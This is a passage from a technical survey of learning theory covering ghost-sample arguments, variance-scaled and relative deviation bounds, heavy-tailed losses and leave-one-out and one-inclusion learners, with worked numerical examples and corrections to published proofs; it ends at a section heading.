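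Panchenko proves a version for real-valued classes with a finite VC dimension d (in the sense that applies to such functions), without assuming that the losses are bounded. Let U = K√(d ln n / n) + √(t/n), where K is a constant, and suppose 4U² < 1. Then for t ≥ ln 2, outside an event of probability at most 2 exp(1 − (√t − √(ln 2))²), every h satisfies

|R(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ 2U √( (Var(h) + Var_S(h)) / (1 − 4U²) ).

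An older inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which holds only for zero–one loss and in one direction, scales the deviation by √R(h) instead. The variance of a loss can be far smaller than its mean, for example when the loss is always close to 0.9.

To prove this, Panchenko looks for a penalty Φ(h), computed from the pooled sample, that bounds the randomly signed averages for all h at once with probability above one half when the pairs are fixed. Talagrand's inequality for random signs then shows that exceeding Φ(h) by a large multiple of √(W(h)/n) is exponentially rare. This gives the tail bound that the corollary needs, and averaging over S′ replaces Φ(h) and W(h) with functions of S.

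These functions may still contain unknown population quantities. For zero–one loss we could solve for R(h), but for a general loss Var(h) is a separate unknown. Oliveira and Thompson (2017) meet this problem in stochastic optimisation in *Sample average approximation with heavier tails I*. They study losses that change with the parameters at a rate of at most L(z), which varies between observations and needs only a finite mean square. Panchenko's inequality gives a deviation bound proportional to the square root of the sum of the sample and population means of L². To remove the population mean, they add the fourth-moment condition (E L⁴)^(1/4) ≤ κ (E L²)^(1/2). The population mean is then at most 4/3 of the sample mean with high probability.

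The printed failure probability, exp(−n/(4κ²)), is too small. Suppose L is 1 with probability 1/10,000 and 0 otherwise, so that κ = 10. A sample of 10,000 observations has no 1s, and so a mean of 0, about 37% of the time, but under the printed formula the probability of this is at most exp(−25). The standard lower-tail inequality for non-negative variables gives exp(−n/(32κ⁴)), which is still negligible when n is much larger than κ⁴, but a sample of 10,000 is far too small for κ = 10.

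### What may depend on the pooled sample

The penalty Φ(h), like every data-dependent object in a ghost-sample proof, can depend on the pooled sample but must also stay the same under swaps. The random signs represent swaps, so if a swap also changes the penalty, the signed average with the old penalty no longer has the same distribution as the original comparison.

W(h) passes this test because squaring removes the sign. The number of labellings of the pooled sample, the sum R_S(h) + R_S′(h), and any distance between hypotheses that treats the two observations in each pair alike also pass. The MIT notes use such a distance to build a cover, a finite list of hypotheses that comes close to every member of the class. Training error, training variance, the learner's choice h_S and V(h) all fail. The proof can still use V(h) because it enters only after the swaps, when we average over S′. Putting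 V(h) into the two-sample inequality before swapping would make the proof invalid.

Here is what goes wrong if we use the training variance too early. Take a single cut-off, fixed in advance, with true risk 0.0001. Replace W(h) by 2R_S(h)(1 − R_S(h)), which looks like a reasonable estimate of it. With t = ln 20, the supposed two-sample bound is

R_S′(h) − R_S(h) ≤ √( 4 R_S(h)(1 − R_S(h)) t / n ),

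with probability at least 0.95. When the cut-off makes no training errors the right-hand side is 0, so the bound implies that it makes no ghost errors either. But a cut-off with this risk makes no errors on 10,000 training observations with probability 0.37, and at least one error on the ghost sample with probability 0.63. The bound therefore fails at least 23% of the time. If a pair contains one error, W(h) counts it wherever it falls, while the training variance misses it in exactly the cases where the ghost error is higher.

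The rule also applies to priors. In this context a prior is a set of weights π(h), adding up to at most 1, that divides δ among the hypotheses in the union bound. If the weights are unchanged by swaps, then with probability at least 1 − δ over S and S′, every h with positive weight satisfies

R_S′(h) − R_S(h) ≤ √( 2 W(h) ln(1/(δπ(h))) / n ).

Suppose someone looks at S, gives weight 1 to the rule h_S that memorises it, and applies the formula. With coin-flip labels, the rule's training error is 0 and W(h_S) is about 1/2, so the formula limits its ghost error to 0.017, but the actual ghost error is about 0.5. The bound fails because swapping a pair changes which label the rule has memorised, so the weight would have to move to a different rule. A legitimate prior must treat all 2^10,000 ways of choosing one observation from each pair alike. If it spreads its weight evenly over the corresponding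 rules, the bound becomes 0.83, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

This suggests a general way to repair a list of hypotheses built from S alone, by adding every hypothesis that would have been on the list after some set of swaps. Suppose a proof lists only the thresholds at training points, plus one below them all. This list has 10,001 entries and changes when we swap. Adding the thresholds at ghost points gives the familiar 20,001 and hardly changes the final bound. For the memorising rule, the same repair adds 2^10,000 entries, so a proof that used the original list would have missed the whole complexity of the learner. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues, 2002) develops a version of VC theory for classes that the data select, with a measure of complexity designed for them.

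Work on PAC-Bayesian bounds, which concern learners that output a probability distribution over hypotheses, has its own names for priors that follow this rule. *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* calls them partially exchangeable, and notes that someone who has the unlabelled shadow sample can use them to improve on Vapnik's bounds. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) calls them almost exchangeable. There the prior may depend on all 2n examples as long as it has no information about which are the training examples. The complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner's distribution is from the prior, averaged over the ghost sample. For some of these priors, the observed data alone are enough to compute this average or at least a good upper bound on it.

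### A bound for each trained network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, go through all of these stages in one proof. They want a bound whose complexity term belongs to the trained network itself, not to the class it came from. Their measure of complexity, the pointwise dimension of f at scale ε, is

ln( 1 / π(B(f, ε)) ),

where π is a prior probability distribution over hypotheses and B(f, ε) is the set of hypotheses within distance ε of f. It is small when the prior puts a lot of weight on hypotheses that behave much like f.

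They first prove a guarantee that holds jointly for S and S′. The squared distance between two hypotheses is the mean squared difference of their losses on S plus the same quantity on S′, so swapping points between the samples leaves it unchanged. The prior may also depend on both samples, as long as swaps leave it unchanged too. With high probability over the pair (S, S′), the theorem bounds R_S′(f) − R_S(f) for all f at once by a penalty that combines the pointwise dimension at many scales. Someone who has only S cannot use this bound yet, because the distance depends on S′.

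The next step averages over S′, for a prior that is independent of both samples. Li and Xu use the same comparison as Panchenko, that the penalised deviation on S is at most the average over S′ of the penalised two-sample deviation. They apply Jensen's inequality to an exponential function where Panchenko uses (x − a)₊. The penalty is now an average over ghost samples, and a further lemma replaces it, up to a constant factor and a term of order 1/√n, by the penalty for an averaged distance. The squared distance becomes

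(mean squared difference of losses on S) + (expected squared difference on a new observation).

This lemma needs a prior that does not change with the ghost sample, so the freedom to use a swap-invariant prior is lost at this point. For losses between 0 and 1, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ over S, every f satisfies

R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ C ( inf { α + (1/√n) ∫ √( ln(1/π(B(f, ε))) ) dε } + √( ln(2 ln(2n)/δ) / n ) ).

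The integral runs from α to √2, the infimum is over α in the same range, and C is a constant that Li and Xu do not specify.

Suppose, for example, that we are learning a threshold, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and a uniform prior for the cut-off. Two thresholds have different losses only on inputs between them, so the squared distance is about twice the gap between the cut-offs. For a cut-off in the middle, the ball of radius ε has prior weight of about ε² until it covers everything at ε = 1. With α = 0, the term in curly brackets is about 1.25/√n, or 0.0125 for n = 10,000. If all the inputs lie between 0.500 and 0.501 and the prior stays uniform, most of its weight falls where there are no data. The term then rises to about 0.030 for a cut-off in the middle of the inputs. A prior that could adapt to the pooled sample would avoid this increase.

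For fully connected networks, Li and Xu bound the pointwise dimension through the features, the values that each layer passes on to the next. Roughly, the gap is at most of order

√( (1/n) Σ (width of layer + width of previous layer) × (effective number of feature directions) ),

where the sum runs over layers. A direction counts only if the features vary enough along it. A very wide network can therefore have a small complexity if its features occupy few directions. But the matrix that determines these directions inherits the mixed distance, so it adds the features on the training sample to their second moments in the population. The theorem is valid for every network within a given norm, assuming that the population moments are finite and that bounds are available on how strongly each layer affects the output. Nobody can evaluate it from S alone.

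Replacing the mixed matrix with the observed one requires a further condition. In each layer, a feature direction is active if the observed features have more energy along it than a chosen cut-off, and inactive otherwise. The population energy must be at most a constant times the observed energy along active directions, and at most a constant times the cut-off along inactive ones. This must hold simultaneously for all layers, weights and scales.

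The condition excludes rare but important features. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 except on one input in 10,000, where it outputs 100. With probability 0.37 it outputs 0 on every input in a training sample of size n = 10,000, and the observed matrix then has no energy in its direction. The population part of the mixed matrix, which is n times the mean square, still has energy 10,000 × 0.0001 × 100² = 10,000 in that direction. The fourth-moment condition of Oliveira and Thompson has the same difficulty, but here it has to be ruled out for every network the training might produce.

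Li and Xu say that verifying this condition from simpler properties of the features is a substantive open problem. Their experiments nevertheless use the version computed from S. They report that the complexity falls as fully connected networks on the MNIST digits get wider, over widths from 64 to 4,096. This result is evidence about the observed features, but it guarantees something about unseen data only if the condition holds for those networks. They suggest sample splitting as another possible way around the problem, which would mean keeping some real observations out of training.

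## Sharper bounds for small errors and bounds for unbounded losses

The 1971 bound adds the same allowance, 0.107 in the running example, to the training error of every threshold. This is far too much for an accurate threshold. If h has a true risk of 0.01, its training error can't be more than 0.01 too low. The zero–one loss has variance R(h)(1 − R(h)), which is at most R(h), so on 10,000 observations the training error of this h has a standard deviation of only 0.001. The standard deviation is 0.005 for a threshold that errs half the time. An additive bound gives every hypothesis the same allowance, which has to be large enough for the noisiest one in the class.

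Relative deviation bounds avoid this by dividing the gap by the square root of the population risk:

(R(h) − R_S(h)) / √R(h).

This ratio has a standard deviation of at most 1/√n for every h with positive risk. Bousquet and colleagues point out that its fluctuations are more uniform over the class, so hypotheses with a large variance no longer dominate the supremum. If the ratio is at most ε for every h, the gap is at most ε√R(h), which shrinks with the risk. The variance-scaled bound obtained by averaging out the ghost sample has a similar form, but here we apply the ghost-sample argument to the ratio itself.

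### The ratio form of the two-sample lemma

Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove the following for zero–one loss. If nε² > 1, then for every τ > 0

P( sup (R(h) − R_S(h)) / √(R(h) + τ) > ε ) ≤ 4 P( sup F(R_S′(h), R_S(h)) > ε ),

where F(x, y) = (x − y) / √( ½(x + y + 1/n) ).

The constant τ only prevents division by zero, which earlier authors had ignored, and we let it shrink to 0 at the end.

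Fix S, and suppose some hypothesis h₀ has a ratio above ε on the left-hand side. Write R for R(h₀). Then R − R_S(h₀) > ε√R, so the training error is below R − ε√R. Since a training error is never negative, R > ε√R, and hence R > ε² > 1/n.

Now suppose that the ghost error of h₀ is at least R. A larger ghost error raises both the numerator and the denominator of F, so we have to check that F really increases. The derivative of F with respect to x has the same sign as x/2 + 3y/2 + 1/n, which is positive. The derivative with respect to y has the opposite sign to 3x/2 + y/2 + 1/n, so it is negative. We can therefore lower the ghost error to R and raise the training error to R − ε√R, and F can only fall:

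F(R_S′(h₀), R_S(h₀)) ≥ ε√R / √( R − ½(ε√R − 1/n) ).

Because ε√R > ε² > 1/n, the denominator is less than √R, so F is greater than ε.

The number of ghost errors is a binomial variable with n trials and success probability R. Because R is above 1/n, this variable is at least its mean with probability greater than 1/4, and the ghost error is then at least R. So for every bad S, the event on the right-hand side has a conditional probability above 1/4, and averaging over S gives the factor 4.

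The additive lemma halved the gap because it allowed the ghost error to be up to ε/2 below the true risk. The ratio lemma requires the ghost error to be at least as large as the true risk, so it keeps the whole ε.

In the printed proof, Cortes and colleagues write the joint probability as the probability that S is bad times the probability that the ghost error of h₀ reaches its mean, and justify this by independence. The two samples are independent, but h₀ is a function of S, so the second factor varies with S. When S is not bad, for example, h₀ may have a risk far below 1/n, and its ghost error then seldom reaches its mean. The product should be read as an average over S of the conditional probability given S, counting zero for every S that is not bad. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* handles the step this way and writes the hypothesis as h_S.

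The printed proof also requires the ghost error to be strictly above R. This is impossible for a hypothesis that is always wrong, since its ghost error and R are both 1. The argument works if the ghost error is at least R, which is the case the binomial inequality covers.

### The missing binomial step

For a long time nobody in machine learning had proved that inequality. Greenberg and Mohri (2013) trace its history in *Tight Lower Bound on the Probability of a Binomial Exceeding its Expectation*. Vapnik stated it without proof in work on relative deviation bounds. Anthony and Shawe-Taylor, who improved the constant in Vapnik's bound in 1993, used the inequality without a proof or a reference. Jaeger's 2005 attempt at a proof covered only a sufficiently large number of trials. After posting their preprint, Greenberg and Mohri learned of a proof for success probabilities below 1/2, but a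 hypothesis class may contain rules that err more than half the time.

A binomial variable is roughly symmetric when n is large and p is not close to 0 or 1, so it reaches its mean about half the time. The other cases are harder. If we toss two coins that each land heads with probability just above 1/2, the mean number of heads is just above 1. We reach it only if both coins land heads, which has probability barely more than 1/4, so the constant 1/4 cannot be improved. The condition p > 1/n is also needed. With n = 10,000 and p = 0.00001, the mean is 0.1, and the probability of reaching it is the probability of at least one success, which is 0.095.

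Greenberg and Mohri first reduce the problem to finitely many values of p for each n. When p lies between k/n and (k + 1)/n, reaching the mean takes k + 1 successes. The probability of this rises with p, so the worst case is just above k/n. It is then enough to show that a binomial variable with success probability k/n is at most k with probability no more than 3/4, for each k from 1 to n − 1. For k = 1 the probability is

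(1 − 1/n)ⁿ + (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹,

which equals 3/4 at n = 2 and decreases from there. For larger k, they use the Camp–Paulson approximation, a refined normal approximation with an explicit error term, and obtain at most 0.7152.

Bousquet and colleagues sketch the ratio lemma with a factor of 2 and no condition on n, but the lemma is false in that form. Take a single hypothesis with risk 0.00001 and let ε = √0.00001. With n = 10,000, the hypothesis makes no training errors with probability 0.905, and its ratio is then exactly ε. The event on the right-hand side requires at least one ghost error, so twice its probability is at most 0.19. Their final theorem still has the same constants as the one Cortes and colleagues prove.

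Cortes and colleagues note that the factor 4 falls to 3.375 if we require nε² > 2, which hardly changes the final bound.

### From the ratio to a usable bound

The rest of the proof follows the earlier pattern. Fix the pooled sample, and let k be the number of errors that a hypothesis makes on it. The denominator of F depends only on k, so swaps leave it unchanged. The numerator becomes the randomly signed average of the pairwise differences, (1/n) Σ σᵢΔᵢ(h). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that F exceeds ε by

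exp( −nε²(k + 1) / (4 Σ Δᵢ(h)²) ).

Each non-zero difference uses up one error, so the sum of squares is at most k, and the bound is at most exp(−nε²/4). An accurate hypothesis has a smaller denominator in F, but also fewer differences that can fluctuate, and the two effects cancel. The union bound over labellings then gives

P( sup (R(h) − R_S(h)) / √(R(h) + τ) > ε ) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−nε²/4),

where m is the growth function. When nε² ≤ 1 the lemma doesn't apply, but the right-hand side is then above 3 and the inequality is trivial.

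Let L = ln m(2n) + ln(4/δ). Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives ε = 2√(L/n). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2√( R(h) L / n ).

Writing r for the training error, we can treat this as a quadratic inequality in √R(h), whose solution is

√R(h) ≤ √(L/n) + √( r + L/n ).

Squaring this and using √(r + L/n) ≤ √r + √(L/n) gives the usable form:

R(h) ≤ r + 2√( rL/n ) + 4L/n.

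For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, L is 14.29. The last term is 0.0057, which is the whole bound when the training error is 0. With a training error of 0.05, the bound is 0.073, compared with 0.157 for the 1971 bound.

Part of this improvement comes from keeping the whole gap, which the one-sided additive lemma with factor 4 also does. The table compares the resulting bounds on the true risk.

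| Training error | 1971 bound | Additive, whole gap | Ratio, usable form | Ratio, quadratic solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.053 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| 0.0001 (one error) | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.0066 | 0.0059 |
| 0.01 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 0.157 | 0.103 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| 0.08 | 0.187 | 0.133 | 0.107 | 0.104 |
| 0.50 | 0.607 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.556 |

The ratio bound is tighter than the additive bound with the whole gap as long as the ratio bound is below 1/2. When R(h) exceeds 1/2, it overstates the variance R(h)(1 − R(h)) by more than a factor of two. For a threshold with no training errors, Blumer and colleagues' bound of 0.0039 is better than the ratio bound of 0.0057, but the ratio bound barely changes when the threshold makes one error.

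Bounding how far the training error can exceed the true risk requires a separate proof, because the roles of the two errors are not symmetric. Cortes and colleagues divide by √R_S(h) instead and need the ghost error to be at most the true risk. The matching binomial inequality requires R(h) < 1 − 1/n, which they deduce from the size of the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

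R_S(h) ≤ R(h) + 2√( R(h)L/n ) + 4L/n.

Anthony and Bartlett had published two-sided bounds of this kind in 1999, but Cortes and colleagues could not find a full proof in any earlier publication.

### What fails when the loss is unbounded

Many losses have no upper limit. Suppose that misclassifying a patient costs c, an amount that varies between patients and can be arbitrarily large, and that a correct prediction costs nothing. The steps of a ghost-sample proof differ in how much they require of such a loss:

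| Step | Requirement on the loss |
|---|---|
| Swapping pairs | none |
| Ghost average and Jensen's inequality | finite mean |
| Two-sample lemma with Chebyshev's inequality | variances bounded over the class |
| Hoeffding's inequality for random signs | a bound on the sum of squared differences in the pool |
| McDiarmid's inequality | bounded changes |
| Counting labellings, binomial inequality | zero–one values |

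A useful guarantee requires more than a finite mean. Suppose a hypothesis has a loss of 1,000,000 on one observation in a million and 0 otherwise. Its true risk is 1, but with probability 0.99 a sample of 10,000 observations contains only zero losses. One way to exclude such cases is to bound a moment of the loss. Here the second moment, the expected squared loss, is a million, so even a generous bound would rule this hypothesis out.

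Cortes and colleagues use such an assumption to extend the ratio bound. For any non-negative loss, the mean is the integral of the tail probabilities:

R(h) = ∫ P(loss of h > t) dt,

with t running from 0 to infinity. The empirical risk is the same integral with the observed frequencies in place of the probabilities. For each h and t, the event that the loss exceeds t is a zero–one loss, so we can apply the ratio bound to all these events at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every tail probability exceeds its observed frequency by at most ε√P(loss of h > t). Integrating over t gives

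R(h) − R_S(h) ≤ ε ∫ √P(loss of h > t) dt.

An additive bound is useless here because integrating a constant ε over an infinite range gives infinity. The ratio bound works because the deviation it allows shrinks as the tail probability shrinks.

The integral is finite if the loss has a finite moment of some order α above 2. Write M_α for (E lossᵅ)^(1/α), which is measured in the same units as the loss. The integral is then at most

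(1/2)^(2/α) × (α/(α − 2))^((α−1)/α) × M_α.

If only the second moment is assumed to be finite, the integral can be infinite, so Cortes and colleagues apply the ratio bound up to a cut-off and bound the rest of the gap by the tail probabilities. They combine the two parts with Hölder's inequality, which introduces a factor that grows like √ln(1/ε). For α between 1 and 2, they divide by the α-th root of the risk instead of the square root, and the gap shrinks more slowly, like n^(−(α−1)/α) up to logarithms.

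For thresholds with patient costs, the events "h_a errs and c > t" produce at most 20,001² labellings of the pooled sample, so L rises to 24.19. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.117 M₄ if we assume a fourth moment and 0.194 M₂ if we assume only a second. For α = 1.5 the bound is 0.83 M₁.₅, which is almost uninformative because the mean loss can never exceed M₁.₅ anyway.

These bounds depend on a moment of the true distribution, which the learner has to assume. The bound in the opposite direction uses the moment of the observed losses, which the learner can compute. This bound, however, only limits how far the training error exceeds the true risk.

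*Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* improves the dependence on the complexity of the class when α is below 2, though with constants of at least 22. It also replaces the number of labellings with a covering number, the size of the smallest cover of the class on the pooled sample. The bound then applies to classes with too many labellings to count, but a small constant is added to it.

Vapnik had already published one-sided bounds of this kind, with slightly different constants, but Cortes and colleagues believe that the proofs are wrong. They say that a central statement in the 1998 book doesn't follow from its assumption, because one of the integrals covers only part of the range and is too small for the proof. The 2006 book uses Lagrange's method instead, and they could not justify several of the steps. They raise similar doubts about the case α > 2. The new proofs use a different method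 and establish the one-sided results up to constants.

### Non-negative losses have only one heavy tail

Heavy-tailed losses take very large values too often for the usual exponential bounds to apply. One enormous loss can push the training average far above the true risk, but no single observation can push it far below, because a loss is never less than 0. Ruling out a training error that is far too low is therefore easier than the general theory of heavy tails suggests.

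For one fixed hypothesis with a finite second moment, the proof takes two lines. Since exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, the mean of exp(−λ × loss) is at most exp(−λR(h) + λ²M₂²/2) for every λ > 0. Markov's inequality and the best choice of λ then give

P( R(h) − R_S(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −nt² / (2M₂²) ).

Aminian (2026) extended this, for single hypotheses and finite classes, to losses that may have infinite variance but have a finite moment of order p between 1 and 2.

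For an infinite class we need a replacement for McDiarmid's inequality. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, provide one. Let f be a function of n independent observations, and let Dₖ be the most by which f could increase if we changed only the k-th observation. Suppose that the conditional means of Dₖᵖ, given the other observations, always add up to at most V. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

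f − E f ≤ V^(1/p) × ( (p/(p − 1)) ln(1/δ) )^((p−1)/p).

McDiarmid's inequality requires that changing one observation changes f by at most a constant in either direction. Here f may drop by any amount, as long as the possible increases have a finite p-th moment.

This suits the one-sided deviation G(S) = sup (R(h) − R_S(h)). Changing an observation can at most reduce its loss to 0 for every hypothesis, so Dₖ is at most 1/n times the largest loss of any hypothesis on that observation, which is c/n in the example. If the mean of c² is 1, then V is at most 1/n, and G(S) exceeds its mean by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) = 0.0245. McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound half as large for losses between 0 and 1, but no bound for unbounded losses.

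The mean of G(S) is at most twice the Rademacher complexity, since that step requires only finite means. For thresholds, the signed sum is a random walk with steps of size cᵢ. Lévy's maximal inequality bounds the expected maximum of this walk by √(Σ cᵢ²), so the complexity is at most 1/√n = 0.01. In total, the expected cost of every threshold is at most 0.045 above its average training cost. If we assume instead that c^1.5 has mean 1, the same calculation with p = 1.5 gives 0.19 in place of 0.045, even if the costs have infinite variance.

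These figures are much better than 0.194 and 0.83, but they require a moment of the largest loss over the whole class, while Cortes and colleagues require a moment for each hypothesis separately. In the patient example, the largest loss is c. In importance weighting, where a learner reweights observations to correct for a biased sample, Cortes and colleagues say that often no single function with a finite mean lies above all the losses. For an accurate threshold, M₂ can also be much smaller than the root-mean-square cost of a patient, which narrows the difference between the figures.

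### Swapping batches instead of observations

A one-sided bound does not show that minimising training error finds a nearly optimal hypothesis. The best hypothesis, h*, may have one enormous loss in the sample, causing the learner to choose a worse hypothesis. When losses are heavy-tailed, the probability of this is not exponentially small.

A common remedy is to replace the average by a median of means. We divide the sample into κ batches of m observations, average the losses in each batch, and take the median of the κ averages. One huge loss then distorts only one of the averages. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, prove a uniform guarantee for this estimate, assuming the losses have a finite moment of order p between 1 and 2. Their proof uses two ghost samples, one to symmetrise the mean and the other the median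 of means.

If the estimate for some h is off by more than ε, then at least half of its training batch averages are off by more than ε. For a hypothesis chosen without looking at the ghost sample, nearly all the ghost batch averages are accurate. So when the estimate fails, there are many more bad batches in the training sample than in the ghost sample.

The proof next replaces the class with a finite list. The list must approximate the batch averages of every hypothesis, but it may fail on up to 2 batches in 625. An ordinary cover allows no such failures, which makes it hard to build for unbounded losses.

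Finally, a coin toss for each pair of batches decides whether to swap the training batch with the ghost batch. If 100 pairs contain one bad batch each, the probability that all 100 bad batches land on the training side is 2^(−100). Each batch counts only as good or bad, so the size of the losses no longer matters, and the unbounded loss in effect becomes a zero–one loss.

The resulting sample size is of order

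(v/εᵖ)^(1/(p−1)) × ( ln N + ln(1/δ) ),

where v bounds the p-th central moment of every hypothesis's loss and N is the length of the list. The confidence term is logarithmic in 1/δ, whereas for the ordinary average it can be polynomial. The constants are too large for practical use. The theorem requires at least 7,002 batches, and with p = 2, v = 1 and ε = 0.1 each batch needs 10.24 million observations, or about 72 billion in all.

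## Bounding one algorithm instead of the whole class

The guarantees so far hold for every hypothesis in the class, because the proofs assume nothing about how the learner chooses. If we know the algorithm, we only need to bound the error of the hypothesis it returns. The proof still relies on exchangeability, but we apply it to the algorithm's mistakes, and the logarithm of the growth function often disappears from the bound.

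### Leaving one observation out

Draw n + 1 independent observations. Hide each one in turn, train the algorithm on the other n, and check whether it predicts the hidden label. Let M be the number of hidden observations it gets wrong. Then

E R(h_S) = E M / (n + 1).

To prove this, suppose we hide the last observation. The algorithm then trains on a sample of size n and is tested on a fresh observation, so it errs with probability E R(h_S). The n + 1 observations are exchangeable, so this probability is the same whichever one we hide, and averaging over them gives the identity. The hidden observation is in effect a ghost sample of size one. The proof uses no supremum and loses no constant. Gao and Qian (2026), in *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses*, trace deleting one observation at a time to Lachenbruch and Mickey, who used it to estimate error rates in discriminant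 analysis.

For thresholds, suppose some cut-off labels every patient correctly, and the learner puts its cut-off at the largest training result labelled 1. If we hide that result, the cut-off drops to the next largest result labelled 1, and the learner gets the hidden label wrong. Hiding any other result causes no mistake. So M is at most 1, and for n = 10,000 the expected risk is at most 1/10,001.

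### The one-inclusion rule

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed in 1988 that every class of VC dimension d has a learner with M ≤ d, provided some hypothesis in the class labels all the data correctly. The learner's expected risk is therefore at most d/(n + 1).

The learner looks at all n + 1 inputs, including the one whose label it has to predict, and lists the labellings that the class can produce on them. It joins two labellings by an edge if they differ at exactly one point, which gives the one-inclusion graph. When one label is hidden, either one or two labellings fit the others. If only one fits, the learner predicts the label it gives. If two fit, they are the ends of an edge, and the learner, which has given every edge a direction in advance, predicts the label at the head. It makes a mistake exactly when the true labelling is at the tail, so M is the number of edges that leave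 the true labelling.

It remains to direct the edges so that at most d leave any labelling. We first show that a set U of labellings with VC dimension at most d contains at most d|U| edges, by the same induction that proved the Sauer–Shelah bound. Delete the last point. Let U₁ be the set of labellings that remain, and let U₂ be those that extend to the last point in both ways, so that |U| = |U₁| + |U₂|. Each member of U₂ accounts for one edge between its two extensions. Every other edge of U becomes an edge of U₁, and two edges become the same one only if both its ends are in U₂. Since U₂ has VC dimension at most d − 1, the number of edges in U is at most

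d|U₁| + (d − 1)|U₂| + |U₂| = d|U|.

Hall's theorem, a standard result on matchings, then lets us choose one end of each edge as its tail so that no labelling is the tail of more than d edges.

The graph for thresholds is a path, because moving the cut-off past one point changes one label. Directing every edge towards the labelling with fewer 1s gives the learner described above.

The learner uses different graphs to predict the labels of different new inputs, so its predictions together may not form a hypothesis in the class H. A uniform bound over H therefore doesn't cover this learner.

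### Why the average is not enough

By Markov's inequality, the risk of the one-inclusion rule exceeds d/((n + 1)δ) with probability at most δ. With d = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.002 for δ = 0.05 but 0.2 for δ = 0.0005. For the same change in δ, the bound of Blumer and colleagues for thresholds with no training errors rises only from 0.0039 to 0.0053.

Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the rule always does much better than this, with a risk of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues refuted the conjecture in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022). The rule allows more than one way to direct the edges, and they found one that stays within the limit of d but concentrates the mistakes on a few training samples.

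Their simplest example has inputs 1, 2, …, 2n, all equally likely, and each hypothesis assigns the label 1 to at most one input. This class has VC dimension 1. Let the true label always be 0, and suppose for simplicity that the n training inputs are all different. When every true label is 0, the limit allows one mistake on each set of n + 1 inputs, so we can choose one input in each set that the rule will get wrong if we hide it.

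A training set is bad if the sum of its inputs leaves a chosen remainder on division by 2n + 1. If we choose the most common remainder, at least one training set in 2n + 1 is bad. When a set of n + 1 inputs consists of a bad training set and one further input x, we nominate x. No set gets two nominations, because removing two different inputs x and x* from the same set leaves sums that differ by x − x*, which 2n + 1 does not divide. Coding theorists call these families of bad sets Varshamov–Tenengolts codes. After a bad training sample, the rule labels every unseen input 1 and is wrong half the time. For n = 10,000, this happens with probability at least 1/20,001 but adds only about 1/40,000 to the expected risk, well within the permitted 1/10,001.

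Nominating inputs at random would not work, because each training sample would then get only a few of the mistakes. For any δ from about d/n up to a constant, the general theorem gives a valid rule whose risk is of order d/(nδ) with probability at least δ. It applies to intervals, to half-spaces in two or more dimensions, and to any other class with arbitrarily large star sets, in which one hypothesis has many neighbours that each differ from it at a different point. Thresholds avoid this problem because a hidden label is ambiguous only between the largest training result labelled 1 and the smallest labelled 0, and new results seldom fall in that gap.

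### Letting many rules vote

*Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) repaired the rule by training it many times and taking a vote. For each t from n/4 to n − 1, the learner trains rule t on only the first t observations, and the 3n/4 resulting rules vote. Observation t + 1 is a fresh test for rule t because it was not used in training that rule. Let N be the number of rules that get their next observation wrong, and let R_t be the risk of rule t. A short proof, with slightly different constants from the paper's, goes through the data once forwards and once backwards.

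**Backwards, to bound N.** Reveal the observations from last to first. When t + 1 of them remain, each is equally likely to be in position t + 1. The one-inclusion rule misses at most d of them when it trains on the others, so rule t errs with probability at most d/(t + 1), whatever happened at later positions. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise satisfies E 2^X = 1 + p ≤ exp(p). Multiplying over t gives

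E 2^N ≤ exp( Σ d/(t + 1) ) ≤ exp(d ln 4) = 4^d.

By Markov's inequality, N ≤ 2d + log₂(2/δ) except with probability δ/2.

**Forwards, to bound the risks.** Given the first t observations, rule t errs on the next one with probability R_t. So 2^(−X) has conditional mean 1 − R_t/2, which is at most exp(−R_t/2). Multiplying again, the mean of exp(½ Σ R_t) 2^(−N) is at most 1. Except with probability δ/2, this gives

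Σ R_t ≤ 2N ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ) ≤ 2.78 d + 4 ln(2/δ).

Dividing by 3n/4 shows that the average risk of the rules is at most (3.70 d + 5.34 ln(2/δ))/n. The backward pass works only for rules that don't depend on the order of their training data. The sum of d/(t + 1) starts at t = n/4 because starting at t = 1 would make it about d ln n.

The theorem of Aden-Ali and colleagues has the constant 4.82 on both terms. If the majority is wrong on an input, at least half the rules are wrong on it, so the risk of the vote is at most twice the average risk:

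R(vote) ≤ 9.64 (d + ln(2/δ)) / n.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.013 for a class of VC dimension 10, about half the 0.026 from Blumer and colleagues' argument. For thresholds, the older bound is slightly smaller, at 0.0039 against 0.0045. Hanneke had used uniform convergence to prove a bound of the same order in 2016, but with far larger constants. The voting argument requires only a limit on leave-one-out mistakes, so it also applies to problems where uniform convergence fails. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), for instance, uses it to replace a factor of 1/δ with a logarithm.

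### When no hypothesis is perfect

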